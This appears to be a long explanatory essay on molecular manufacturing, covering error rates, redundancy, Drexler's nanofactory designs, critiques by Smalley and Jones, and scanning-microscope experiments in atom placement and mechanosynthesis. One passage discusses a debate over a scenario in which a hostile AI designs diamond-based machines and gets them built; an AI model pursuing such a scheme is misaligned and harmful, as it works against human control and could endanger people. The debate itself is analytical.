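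Drexler's estimate counts a part as broken once a single atom is out of place. In an archived email exchange about *Nanosystems*, a programmer objected that this seemingly cautious estimate is optimistic, because a damaged machine may keep running and make parts that are subtly wrong. The reply in *Re: Nanodebugging* was that many displaced atoms would have little or no effect, and that a designer can tolerate even dangerous faults if few enough machines have them. This reply is reasonable for a factory that inspects its output but weaker for machines that copy themselves, since one undetected faulty machine could have a great many descendants.

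### Building in spares

The oldest remedy for unreliable parts is to have more of them than the job requires. In lectures at the California Institute of Technology, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, began with three identical machines doing the same calculation and a voting device that passes on the majority result. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the voter malfunctions with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

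η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. With a perfect voter, an error rate of 1 percent falls to 0.03 percent. But real voters are made of the same unreliable components as everything else, and repeated voting cannot bring the error rate below about ε. If ε is one-sixth or more, repeated voting raises the error rate until the result is no better than a coin toss.

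Voting at every step of a long calculation also requires an impossible number of components, because the number triples with each step and would reach about 2 × 10^76 after 160 steps. Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires, counting it as "yes" if at least 93 percent of them are active and "no" if at most 7 percent are. This works if components fail less than about 1 percent of the time. In one example, a computer has 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which makes a mistake once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need 14,000 wires in place of each single wire and, at three tubes per wire, over 100 million tubes. Bundles 25 percent larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

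A molecular factory would need far fewer spares, because its parts would fail far less often. Phoenix's tabletop design contains about 10^17 fabricators, machines that each build one block 0.2 microns wide. At each stage of convergent assembly, larger machines join eight blocks into one twice as wide. At Drexler's damage rate, a fabricator has a 0.024 percent chance of failing in a year. About 35 trillion would fail in that time, and without spares, each failure would leave a hole in the product.

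Phoenix adds a ninth fabricator to each group of eight, so that a group fails only if two of its nine members do. Nine members form 36 pairs, so if each member has a chance q of failing, the group's chance of failing is about 36q². The next level has nine groups where it needs only eight, and higher levels repeat the pattern.

| Width of block (microns) | Number needed | Chance that its maker fails in a year | Expected failures in a year |
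|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one fabricator) | 1.4 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 35 trillion |
| 0.4 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^-6 | 38 billion |
| 0.8 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 370,000 |
| 1.6 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 9.7 × 10^-19 | 0.0003 |
| 3.2 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 3.4 × 10^-35 | 10^-21 |

Phoenix uses four levels of spares. Three would be enough if the damage estimate were exactly right, but if fabricators failed twice as often, the factory would have a 7 percent chance of failing each year. Four levels multiply the mass of the fabricators by (9/8)^4, or about 1.6. With them, the factory could tolerate a failure rate ten times Drexler's estimate and still have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of breaking down in a year.

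This arithmetic holds only if failures are independent. Von Neumann made the same assumption and conceded that a constant, independent failure rate was unrealistic. If one particle of radiation can disable several neighbouring fabricators, it may also disable a spare next to them. Phoenix assumes that moderate shielding leaves only widely separated hits, and says that designers would otherwise have to place the spares farther apart, making the system somewhat slower and less power-efficient.

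When a fabricator breaks, this factory shuts it down instead of repairing it. The damaged block stays inside permanently, and a neighbouring fabricator makes a replacement block. Phoenix expects about ten billion such failures in each three-hour production cycle, and adds a full cycle to the roughly three the factory needs to copy itself.

### Checking parts before joining them

Spares compensate for faults, but cells also prevent many of them through kinetic proofreading. An enzyme that needs one kind of molecule will also pick up similar ones, but the wrong ones bind less tightly and fall off sooner. Suppose this lets through one wrong molecule in every 100. The enzyme can then use fuel to move the molecule into a second state, where it has another chance to fall off before the enzyme joins it to the product. If the second check is as good as the first, one wrong molecule in 10,000 gets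 through. The fuel makes the step between the checks practically one-way. Without the fuel, wrong molecules could enter directly at the second state and skip the first check.

*Direct experimental evidence* measured proofreading in the enzymes that load amino acids onto the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. Proofreading cut errors by a factor of 180, from about one in 100 to about one in 10,000. The paper puts the error rate at about 3 in 10,000 for protein synthesis and, before any later repair, at one in 100 million to one in a billion for DNA copying.

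Accuracy of this kind usually takes energy and time. *Information-to-energy trade-offs and the optimal alphabet of polymer replication* (2026) notes that every extra check uses more fuel and slows the copying. According to *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025), the forward step in some schemes has to become arbitrarily slow to reach the lowest possible error rate, since wrong molecules need time to fall off. But *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) calculates that speed, accuracy and energy use conflict only when a system is already at the limits of what its reaction rates allow. Short of those limits, changing the rates can improve all three at once.

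Proofreading also requires that incorrect parts can detach. *Experimental demonstration of kinetic proofreading inherited in ligation-based information replication* (2025) studied a system that copies information by joining short units along a template. Wrong single units came off about seven times as fast as right ones, but wrong double units held on so firmly that they came off no faster than right ones.

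This is a serious difficulty for machines that build with diamond. A carbon atom bonded in the wrong place will practically never fall off, so the machine would have to check each atom before placing it, or inspect the part afterwards and scrap it if necessary. Merkle's assembler does neither, because its controller receives no feedback, so it would have to place almost every atom correctly the first time. The error rate again depends on heat. If the wrong position has 0.9 electronvolts more energy than the right one, thermal motion will put an atom there about once in 10^15 attempts. Drexler calculated that for many reactions placement errors could be much rarer than radiation damage, but only if the tools hold molecules stiffly enough and the reactions behave as predicted.

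### The error threshold

Errors can also build up from one generation of self-copying machines to the next. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors a lineage can survive.

Suppose that a machine's design consists of L instructions, and that each has a probability u of being wrong after copying. The chance of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Suppose also that machines with the correct design make s times as many copies as faulty ones, and that faulty designs never change back. If x is the share of machines with the correct design, then in the next generation the share is

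x' = sQx / (sx + 1 − x)

The top line counts perfect copies of correct machines, and the bottom line counts all copies. The share stops changing when x' = x, which gives

x = (sQ − 1) / (s − 1)

This is above zero only if sQ is greater than 1. Substituting e^(−uL) for Q and taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

u × L < ln s

If the copying error rate is above a certain threshold, faulty machines appear faster than the correct ones can outgrow them, and the correct design disappears from the population. For a design with a million instructions, if correct machines replicate twice as fast as faulty ones, the threshold is about 7 errors per 10 million instructions copied. Even at 5 per 10 million, only 21 percent of the machines would have the correct design.

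A large advantage over faulty machines helps little, because the allowable error rate rises only with the logarithm of that advantage, s. Raising s from 2 to 1,000 allows an error rate only ten times as high. Improving accuracy helps much more. With s = 2, the error rate of protein synthesis would limit a design to about 2,300 instructions, while an error rate of one in a billion would allow nearly 700 million.

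Much the same limit applies when faulty machines cannot copy themselves at all. Merkle's assembler makes two copies and destroys itself in releasing them, so the population grows only if more than half of the copies work. The fraction that work is e^(−uL), so u × L must be less than ln 2. If L is the machine's half a billion atoms and any misplaced atom is fatal, the error rate per atom must be below 1.4 in a billion. Phoenix gives a similar requirement, "approaching or bettering one in a billion".

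Engineers can avoid this limit for the instructions, because instructions are digital. A computer can store three copies of a file and correct any digit where one copy differs from the other two. It can also attach a 128-bit check value calculated from the whole file, which would miss a random error about once in 3 × 10^38 cases. Every machine could also receive its instructions from one verified master file, so that no errors would pass down from parent to copy. Information stored anywhere in an unreliable computer decays and needs active maintenance (Gács, 1986), but this takes little work. Designers could use the same checks to prevent machines from evolving.

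The methods that correct errors in the instructions do not work on the parts. Comparing three worn gears does not reveal the shape of a good one, and a checksum cannot detect a displaced atom without a measurement of the gear itself. A machine with damaged tools can read a perfect plan correctly and still build a faulty copy, whose own tools may be worse. Atomic precision helps in one respect, since an atom is either in its place or not, so small inaccuracies cannot accumulate as they do when one machine tool makes another. But the factory still has to produce enough working copies, and find and discard the rest.

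### Self-repair in concrete and robots

Engineers have tested self-repair in much larger things, of which concrete is the most relevant to rebuilding a city.

Ordinary concrete can heal fine cracks, up to about 0.05 to 0.15 millimetres wide, when water enters them and reacts with leftover cement. Engineers have tried several ways to extend this healing. Capsules in the concrete break when a crack reaches them and release a mineral agent. Bacteria can produce minerals that fill the crack, plastic tendons can shrink and pull it closed, and a network of channels can deliver a healing fluid. The first British site trial used all four methods in five panels cast beside a road project in Wales.

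Self-healing concrete gives useful but modest results. Construction Briefing reports that it can generally seal cracks only up to a millimetre wide, whatever the method. Healing is also slow, and several laboratories that tested concrete with a mineral healing agent followed the cracks for six months and found that the results varied widely. *First UK Commercial Deployment of Microcapsule-Based Self-Healing Reinforced Concrete* describes 12 months of monitoring on a working site, where indicators of durability improved. A capsule works only once because breaking it uses up its contents. Channels allow repeated healing, but only if someone keeps them supplied and unblocked. Kevin Paine of the University of Bath, who has worked on the material for about a decade, considers the main methods ready for use but says the question is whether they can be scaled up.

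Robots can recover faster, at least in the parts designed for it. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes a one-legged robot whose tendon contains a link made of an alloy that melts at 47 °C. In earlier links of this type, an oxide film on the broken surfaces weakened the healed joint. This robot uses its own motor to slosh the molten metal, which breaks up the film. After a landing broke the link and the robot healed it, the robot did 13 squats without breaking it again. In bench tests, a healed link held tens of kilograms. Thirteen squats is a short test, though, and the method repairs only that link.

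### Mending or replacing

To repair themselves, the robot and the concrete both need four things in the right place. The first is something that responds to damage, even if it is only a capsule that breaks when a crack reaches it. The others are spare material, energy to melt it, move it or make it react, and a path for it to reach the break. Concrete meets these conditions easily because a crack lets water in and takes little material to fill. A crack half a millimetre wide, a metre long and ten centimetres deep takes only 50 cubic centimetres of filler, whereas replacing the wall around it could take tonnes of concrete.

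A molecular fabricator, by contrast, could easily take longer to repair than to replace. A solid diamond block of the same size contains about 1.4 billion atoms, and at Phoenix's figure of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, building it would take about 25 billionths of a joule. To repair a fabricator, another machine would have to find one displaced atom among a similar number of atoms, open the structure without doing further damage, and put the atom back.

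Repair is worthwhile when the damage is small compared with the object and easy to find and reach. Replacement is cheaper when units are small, identical and easy to disconnect, or in a fast-growing economy where equipment only has to last a year. For a buried water main, however, digging down to the pipe may cost more than the new pipe itself. Cheap molecular manufacturing would reduce the price of the pipe, but someone or something would still have to find the leak and reach it.

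## Design studies of molecular factories, and the dispute over them

Engineers worked out these spares and error limits for factories that have been designed but never built. Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains the most thorough design, and most later designs and objections start from it.

### How the factory would work

Freitas and Merkle summarise the design as a machine weighing about a kilogram that makes a one-kilogram object, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. The machine starts with a solution of small organic molecules and builds the object in four steps.

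1. Sorting: rotors at the inlet have pockets that fit only one kind of molecule. Each pocket picks up a molecule from the liquid and releases it inside, and a series of rotors removes nearly all the impurities. The mechanism also turns the molecules to face the same way.
2. Preparation: machinery inside the factory fixes the molecules to small holders and converts them into highly reactive fragments.
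3. Milling: belts and rollers carry the fragments past a line of unfinished parts. Where two belts meet, they press a fragment against a part, and a few atoms bond to it. Each station repeats a single reaction, like a station on a bottling line.
4. Block assembly: once the blocks are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, computer-controlled arms take over from the mills and finish the product by convergent assembly.

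The whole system has ten stages. To explain why so few are enough, Drexler uses the example of robots building a car from a thousand pieces. Smaller robots have built each of those pieces from a thousand smaller ones, and so on down. Ten levels would allow for 10^30 pieces, far more than the number of atoms in a car.

The chemistry works by pushing, twisting and pulling. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) illustrates one reaction Drexler proposed for adding carbon. A tool presses a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece. The tool then turns 90 degrees, breaking half of its double bond with the group, and pulls away to break the other half.

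A factory that makes its own weight in an hour could copy itself in an hour, given full closure. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Drexler also claimed in *Nanosystems* that a production system could double the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Both figures assume that feedstock and power arrive as fast as the machinery can use them.

The design's claimed energy surplus looks almost too good. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the factory would combine its hydrogen-rich feedstock with oxygen, releasing about 15 megajoules of usable energy per kilogram of product. The machinery would turn about 3 megajoules of this into heat, leaving a surplus of 12. At a kilogram an hour, that is about 800 watts of heat and 3.3 kilowatts of spare power.

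However, the surplus comes from the feedstock, which is a fuel. Factories could run on natural gas for as long as someone supplied it, but a system that made its own feedstock from air and sunlight would first have to supply that energy itself. Diamond releases about 33 megajoules per kilogram when it burns to carbon dioxide, so making diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least that much. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder's solar film would deliver, diamond equipment weighing a kilogram per square metre could double no faster than about once a week, however good the factory was.

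Energy losses would slow it further. Drexler's estimates for the chemical steps range from 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, if nearly every reaction can run almost reversibly, to 100 if designers make no effort to save energy. *Nanomedicine* reports Merkle's comment that essentially all current proposals are quite wasteful. Freitas and Merkle call a proposed assembler's efficiency very low, because it would lose about as much energy as each new bond contains. That is about 56 megajoules per kilogram of diamond, enough to limit the same square metre of equipment to one doubling every 11 days even if supplying the feedstock took no energy. Phoenix's factory, at 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, would need six months to double.

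In his popular account of the factory, Drexler gives an error rate of one in a trillion and says that large products could have "just a few atoms out of place". A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so about 50 trillion would be out of place at that rate. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler expects one error in 10^15 for mature systems, which would still leave 50 billion atoms out of place. Defects this rare would hardly weaken a water pipe, but they could matter in a molecular machine that one displaced atom can jam.

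### Why the free-floating assembler disappeared

*Nanosystems* also sketches the older idea of a free-floating assembler, this one a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. It could tolerate an error rate as high as one misplaced atom in 100 million. At that rate, about 82 percent of the copies would have no misplaced atoms, more than the half that Merkle's assembler would need.

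A single assembler is too slow to make anything large. Phoenix calculates that a machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Large products therefore require an enormous number of machines, and if they are all independent assemblers, each one needs its own sealed chamber, controls and full set of tools.

Hall compares two systems. The simpler one is a robot arm that receives broadcast instructions. Hall thinks it would need at least ten million atoms. The more complex one uses conveyors and general-purpose arms to assemble gears, shafts, bearings, pipes and other parts made by about 100 molecular mills. No mill can copy itself, but as a group they can make all the parts of another factory. The mills also never have to stop and change tools, whereas Drexler's general-purpose arm has to withdraw each used tool through its hollow centre and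 bring up a new one.

Specialisation makes a mature factory safer and simpler to run, but it makes the first one harder to build. A single working assembler can start copying itself, whereas a factory of specialised mills cannot copy itself until every kind of mill exists and all of them work together.

At a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) later proposed a first step meant to be easier. Devices with frames and moving parts 50 to 100 nanometres in size would assemble themselves from large molecules in a liquid. Each device would move a tool like a 3D printer does. The tool would make one spot on the workpiece reactive, and a building block from the liquid would attach there. A milligram of components would be enough for about a trillion devices. This design needs neither a vacuum nor diamond, but it still has to lead to the harder materials that give the *Nanosystems* factory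 its speed and strength.

### A set of tools for building diamond

Freitas and Merkle took the direct route and tried to specify the reactions for building with diamond from the start. Their published study, *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, proposes nine molecular tools to be used in a very high vacuum. Three of them do most of the work:

- The hydrogen abstraction tool pulls a hydrogen atom off the surface. Hydrogen normally caps a diamond surface and keeps it from reacting, so removing an atom creates a reactive site.
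- The dimer placement tool puts a pair of carbon atoms on the reactive site.
- The hydrogen donation tool caps the site again once the carbon is in place.

The other six are two handles, three tools that carry carbon or germanium groups, and one that transfers hydrogen. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the project took three years and covered 65 reaction sequences, including all plausible unwanted side reactions. The tools could make diamond, carbon sheets and tubes, and more tools, and could recharge one another after use.

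In calculations, the set therefore achieves closure for tool tips, but it does not include the arms that would move the tips, or the pumps, motors and controls. The researchers modelled the reactions with density functional theory (DFT), which estimates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons across space. A $3 million experimental programme began in October 2008 to try some of the reactions with real microscope tips.

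### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought that assemblers were impossible. His 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, said they would "never" arrive. Smalley called the two main problems "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A reaction involves several atoms at once, and an assembler would need many fingers to control each of them. Because the fingers are made of atoms too, they would be too thick to fit into the space. They would also bond to the atoms they were holding and could not always let go.

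In the exchange that Baum published, Drexler replied that assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes. An enzyme holds whole molecules in the right position rather than gripping every atom, and the atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but argued that because they work in water, they cannot make steel, copper, silicon or almost any other material that modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler, if he had in mind a kind of enzyme that worked without water, what its chemistry was.

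Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together and keep them away from other molecules they might react with, and groups of atoms built into the tool could do what the surrounding liquid does for an enzyme. Smalley replied that all the atoms in two reacting molecules move at once, so the reaction follows a path through a space of many dimensions, while an arm can push in only a few. He argued that the arm would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

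Smalley's argument about fingers does not show that Drexler's design is impossible, because the design does not use them. His misreading is understandable, since *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Drexler has since called "atom by atom" construction a technically inaccurate popularisation. The claim that precise chemistry needs water is also too strong. Manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas without water or enzymes, although they cannot choose where each atom goes.

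Smalley's best point is that an arm could carry out only a short list of reactions. Atoms follow the easiest path on their own, so the arm does not have to steer every one. But the designer has to find reactions in which the right path is much easier than all the others, and nobody can tell in advance how many of these exist. A short list would rule out a machine that can build anything, but a factory that builds only with carbon and hydrogen might manage with nine tools if they all work.

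### Thermal motion and unstable surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful criticism in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and agrees that it does not obviously break any physical law. Living cells already prove that molecular machines can work. But he thinks advocates seriously underestimate how much random thermal motion and strong surface forces would interfere with machines modelled on ordinary engineering.

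Advocates usually reply, as in the Foresight Institute's *nanotechnology debate round 1 to merkle over moskovits*, that *Nanosystems* already calculates the effect of thermal motion. The main formula comes from treating the arm as a spring:

σ² = k_B T / k_s

Here σ is the typical distance by which the tip strays from its target, k_B T is the energy of thermal motion, and k_s is the arm's stiffness, meaning the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. Drexler designed the arms to be short and thick because the tip of a stiffer arm strays less.

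At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would typically stray from its target by about 0.02 nanometres (σ). Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. The relative likelihood of finding the tip a distance d from its target is e^(−d² / 2σ²), or about one in 1.6 trillion for a whole atomic spacing. That is close to Drexler's error rate, and making the arm about a quarter stiffer would lower it to one in 10^15. But if a wrong reaction could happen at only half an atomic spacing, the figure for the original arm would be about one in 1,100.

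Thermal motion therefore does not rule out precise placement, but the error rate depends on how close the nearest wrong reaction is. Jones notes that the problems would be worst for devices in ordinary surroundings and less serious at very low temperatures in a very high vacuum. A sealed factory would be easier to keep clean than a free-roaming machine, though Drexler did not intend it to be very cold.

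Surface forces make small parts stick together. In the comments on Jones's article, Phoenix named superlubricity as one remedy. It occurs when the atoms of two smooth, rigid surfaces do not line up, so the bumps on one cannot settle into the hollows on the other and the surfaces slide with very little friction. This could work for a bearing, but it does not help with a loose fragment that sticks in the wrong place.

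Philip Moriarty raised the problem of unstable surfaces in the same discussion. Atoms at the surface of a crystal have no neighbours on one side, so they often shift and bond to each other, a process called reconstruction. A building plan that assumes they are still in place will then be wrong from the start. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen well, because diamond capped with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces that keep their regular pattern. But the tools have to remove some of that hydrogen to build anything, and Moriarty expected similar trouble with every other material. Phoenix argued that the method did not depend on one material or one kind of chemistry, and that engineering design mattered more. Moriarty has the better argument here, since the engineering cannot begin until the chemistry produces a reliable part.

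Jones also objects that nobody has shown how to get from present technology to the factory. Drexler prefers to start with soft machines made of protein or similar molecules, but it is unclear how those would build hard ones. Freitas and Merkle prefer to start with diamond, and immediately face Moriarty's problem. Many components in *Nanosystems* also remain what Jones calls "black boxes", with a known purpose but no worked-out mechanism. Jones presents all of these as objections about difficulty.

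### The 2006 review

The National Research Council published *A Matter of Size* (2006) after the US Congress asked for an independent opinion. The committee began with self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and settle into a stable pattern. This already works for materials and simple devices, but it cannot produce very complex products on its own because it cannot correct errors, and each added part raises the chance of a mistake. If each joint has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, about 37 percent of products with 1,000 joints will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 products with 10,000 joints will be.

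That result favours a factory with machines to position and check the parts. The committee said that, to make large objects, such factories would need very low error rates, very high speeds and nearly perfect energy efficiency. It acknowledged technical arguments for all three but concluded, as Open Philanthropy quotes it, that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

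Both sides have claimed support from this conclusion. The committee did not identify any specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, which is some evidence that the design contains no simple mistake, but it had no experimental results on which to base a prediction. The Nanofactory Collaboration emphasises that the committee recommended experiments to test the theoretical models, and this recommendation suggests that its members did not regard the idea as nonsense. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting in a review that it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found only two pages on the subject in that review, and they seemed to concern Drexler's earlier assemblers more than the factory.

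Open Philanthropy's interviews with five people who knew the field showed less disagreement than the public dispute suggests. The interviewees generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. The five differed most on how long it would take to develop. Drexler and Phoenix thought a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three expected it to take longer.

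### The cost of simulating the chemistry

In 2023 the online essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* revived the argument. It responded to a scenario in which a hostile AI designs diamond-based machines and quickly gets them built. The essay stressed how little anyone had made by diamond mechanosynthesis and how much computing power it takes to simulate the reactions accurately.

Simulation is difficult because the electrons all affect one another. With one of the most trusted methods, the computing required grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so simulating ten times as many electrons takes ten million times as much computing. With DFT it grows only as the third power, so the same increase takes 1,000 times as much, but the results are less reliable. Standard versions of DFT also leave out much of the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces unless the user adds a correction.

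DFT calculations of the energy barrier to a reaction can easily be off by 0.2 electronvolts, which at room temperature changes the predicted rate by a factor of more than 2,000. A side reaction predicted to be rare could therefore be common in the laboratory.

Critics of the essay replied that a fast approximation may exist even when the exact method takes a great deal of computation. Predicting how a protein folds is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet AlphaFold does it well for most natural proteins. An advanced AI might find patterns that people have missed, or choose designs for which simple calculations are reliable, such as large, rigid parts that move slowly. The critics also argued that slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence of what a far more capable AI could do.

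The essay's defenders had a good answer to the comparison with proteins, which was that AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. The archive now holds hundreds of thousands of structures. No comparable collection exists for reactions between diamond tools and diamond surfaces. Without measurements, neither a person nor an AI can be sure which approximations to trust, and collecting the measurements takes laboratory work.

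The steep growth in the amount of computation needed is less of an obstacle than the essay's defenders suggested. Only the tool tip and the few dozen atoms nearest to it need the most accurate method, and researchers can already apply it to groups of about that size. Simpler models are good enough for a gear or an arm that makes and breaks no bonds. The lack of data is a stronger reason to doubt that an AI could design a working factory without experiments, but it does not show that the factory is impossible. Faster design would still save time between experiments.

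### What a design can establish without a prototype

Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes a description of it as studying "the timeless implications of known physical law". The example given is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed that rockets could reach space long before anyone built one that did.

A design study can refute a general claim of impossibility. If someone argues that thermal motion makes all molecular machinery inaccurate, a sound calculation showing that one stiff arm would be accurate enough refutes the claim. A study can also set a minimum for what future machines could do. If a design with simple parts works under cautious assumptions, better machines should be possible. This conclusion holds even if nobody builds that particular design.

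Showing that a complete factory would work is much harder, because every essential part has to work. If a design depends on 20 parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the whole design has only a 12 percent chance. Drexler's defence is to offer alternatives, which is why *Nanosystems* examines several ways of building diamond. With two independent options for each part, each with the same 90 percent chance, the whole design's chance rises to 82 percent.

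The argument is weakest in assuming that the alternatives are independent. If diamond surfaces rearrange themselves unexpectedly, or DFT misjudges one kind of reaction, several of them could fail together. Tsiolkovsky faced less of this risk because his equation for a rocket's speed follows from the conservation of momentum, which physicists had already tested thoroughly. Drexler's factory depends on reactions that nobody had tried when he designed it.

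The design studies therefore make a fair case that no known law forbids a molecular factory, but their case for any particular speed or error rate is much weaker. Testing the error rate would be a large undertaking. If Drexler's popular figure is right, a tool should make about one mistake in a trillion operations. Performing that many would take 12 days at a million operations a second, but a microscope tip performing one operation a minute would need 1.9 million years.

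## Experiments that place atoms and molecules, and what AI adds

Researchers can already place single atoms and molecules where they want, though only a few at a time. Most of this work uses the scanning tunnelling microscope, for which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics. Two recent experiments with it bear directly on molecular manufacturing. An AI system arranged molecules on copper in one, and researchers built small carbon structures by mechanosynthesis in the other.

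### How the microscope sees and moves a molecule

The microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface that conducts electricity. Electrons can cross a gap this narrow by quantum tunnelling, so a small voltage produces a tiny current. The current falls roughly tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens. As the tip scans the surface, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and a computer turns the record of the tip's height into an image that can show single atoms.

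To move a molecule, the operator lowers the tip until its pull or push is strong enough to slide the molecule, drags the tip sideways, and then raises it. In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel (Physics World, *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal*).

The end of the tip causes much of the trouble. The arrangement of its last few atoms affects both the image and the force on the molecule, but the operator usually doesn't know that arrangement, and working so close to the surface can change it. The operator then has to stop and restore the tip.

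### An AI system that arranges molecules on copper

Researchers have been automating the placement of atoms and molecules for years. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that a computer-controlled microscope had assembled cobalt atoms into simple shapes without human intervention. Later groups used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning* (Leinen, Esders and colleagues, 2020) describes using it on single molecules, and *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (Chen et al., 2022) describes using it on silver atoms.

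At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, used the technique to build a larger pattern out of carbon monoxide molecules. An image-recognition program, trained on about 100 labelled images, finds the molecules in each scan. Another program pairs them with target positions so as to keep the distances short. The learning agent then chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip, and the microscope drags one molecule towards its target. A new scan shows where the molecule ended up, and the program calculates the reward:

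reward = 10 × (1 − d / d0) if d ≥ ε, or 100 if d < ε

Here d is the molecule's distance from its target, d0 is the distance at the start, and ε is the largest error the researchers accept. For a small test structure they set ε at 0.3 nanometres, so a molecule could be off target by the width of one copper atom and still count as a success.

The team began by moving molecules with random settings. Few of these moves worked, so the researchers made more with settings from a narrower range they knew to be promising, then trained the agent on the records before giving it control of the microscope. In the test structure, its rewards rose over about the first 120 moves as it settled on low voltages, high currents and slow movement. These settings make physical sense because a high current at a low voltage means the tip is very close to the surface and holds the molecule firmly.

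Some of the other software uses no learning. If a molecule gets stuck, the system aims beyond the target or pulls along the rows of copper atoms, where sliding takes less energy. It also uses one molecule as a fixed landmark to correct for the microscope's slow drift.

The finished pattern of 37 molecules forced the electrons at the copper surface into a honeycomb arrangement like that of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Measurements showed the dip in conductance expected of this arrangement.

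Narasimha and colleagues call the system semi-automated. The AI did most of the repetitive work, but the researchers arranged part of the pattern by hand to calibrate distances, and retrained the agent when they installed a new tip. When molecules repeatedly moved the wrong way, a sign that the tip had changed, an operator had to stop the system and restore the tip.

Some sources give a building time of about 25 hours, but Narasimha and colleagues report neither a total time nor an overall success rate. If that figure is right, each molecule took about 40 minutes. Dragging took up very little of that time, since a molecule moving at one nanometre a second covers ten nanometres in ten seconds. Scanning, failed moves and work on the tip would account for most of the rest.

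This is arranging rather than manufacturing, because the molecules rest on the copper without bonding to one another and would not stay in place at room temperature.

### Building with carbon

Mechanosynthesis has to form strong bonds as well as position atoms and molecules. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company backed by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, has been working on forming these bonds with a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. Freitas and Merkle, who designed the nine-tool set for building diamond, coauthored its papers.

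Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, replaced the microscope's sharp tip with a silicon chip that ends in a clean, flat area tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules of a single type are scattered on another silicon surface below it. As the chip passes over a molecule, the current through the molecule produces an image of the chip's flat end. The molecule can then react at a chosen spot on the chip, which is the workpiece.

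The researchers first used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip, and succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts. They set the voltage to zero so that motion alone drove the reaction. According to their calculations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen from moving across when the surfaces are far apart, but the barrier disappears once they are close enough. The reaction can then happen even at 4.4 kelvin (about −269 °C), where thermal motion is far too weak to help.

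Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon. Their tool is a rigid cage of atoms on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the pair and keeps it from reacting too early. To place the carbon, the researchers:

1. removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive silicon atoms;
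2. moved the tool away from that spot and raised the voltage to knock off its iodine cap;
3. lined up the tool with the reactive spot, set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each try and taking an image after each one;
4. pulled the surfaces apart once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, which broke its bond to the germanium and left the pair on the chip.

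They repeated this with fresh tools to make an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. They also added second pairs of carbon atoms to pairs already in place, forming new carbon–carbon bonds and four-atom chains.

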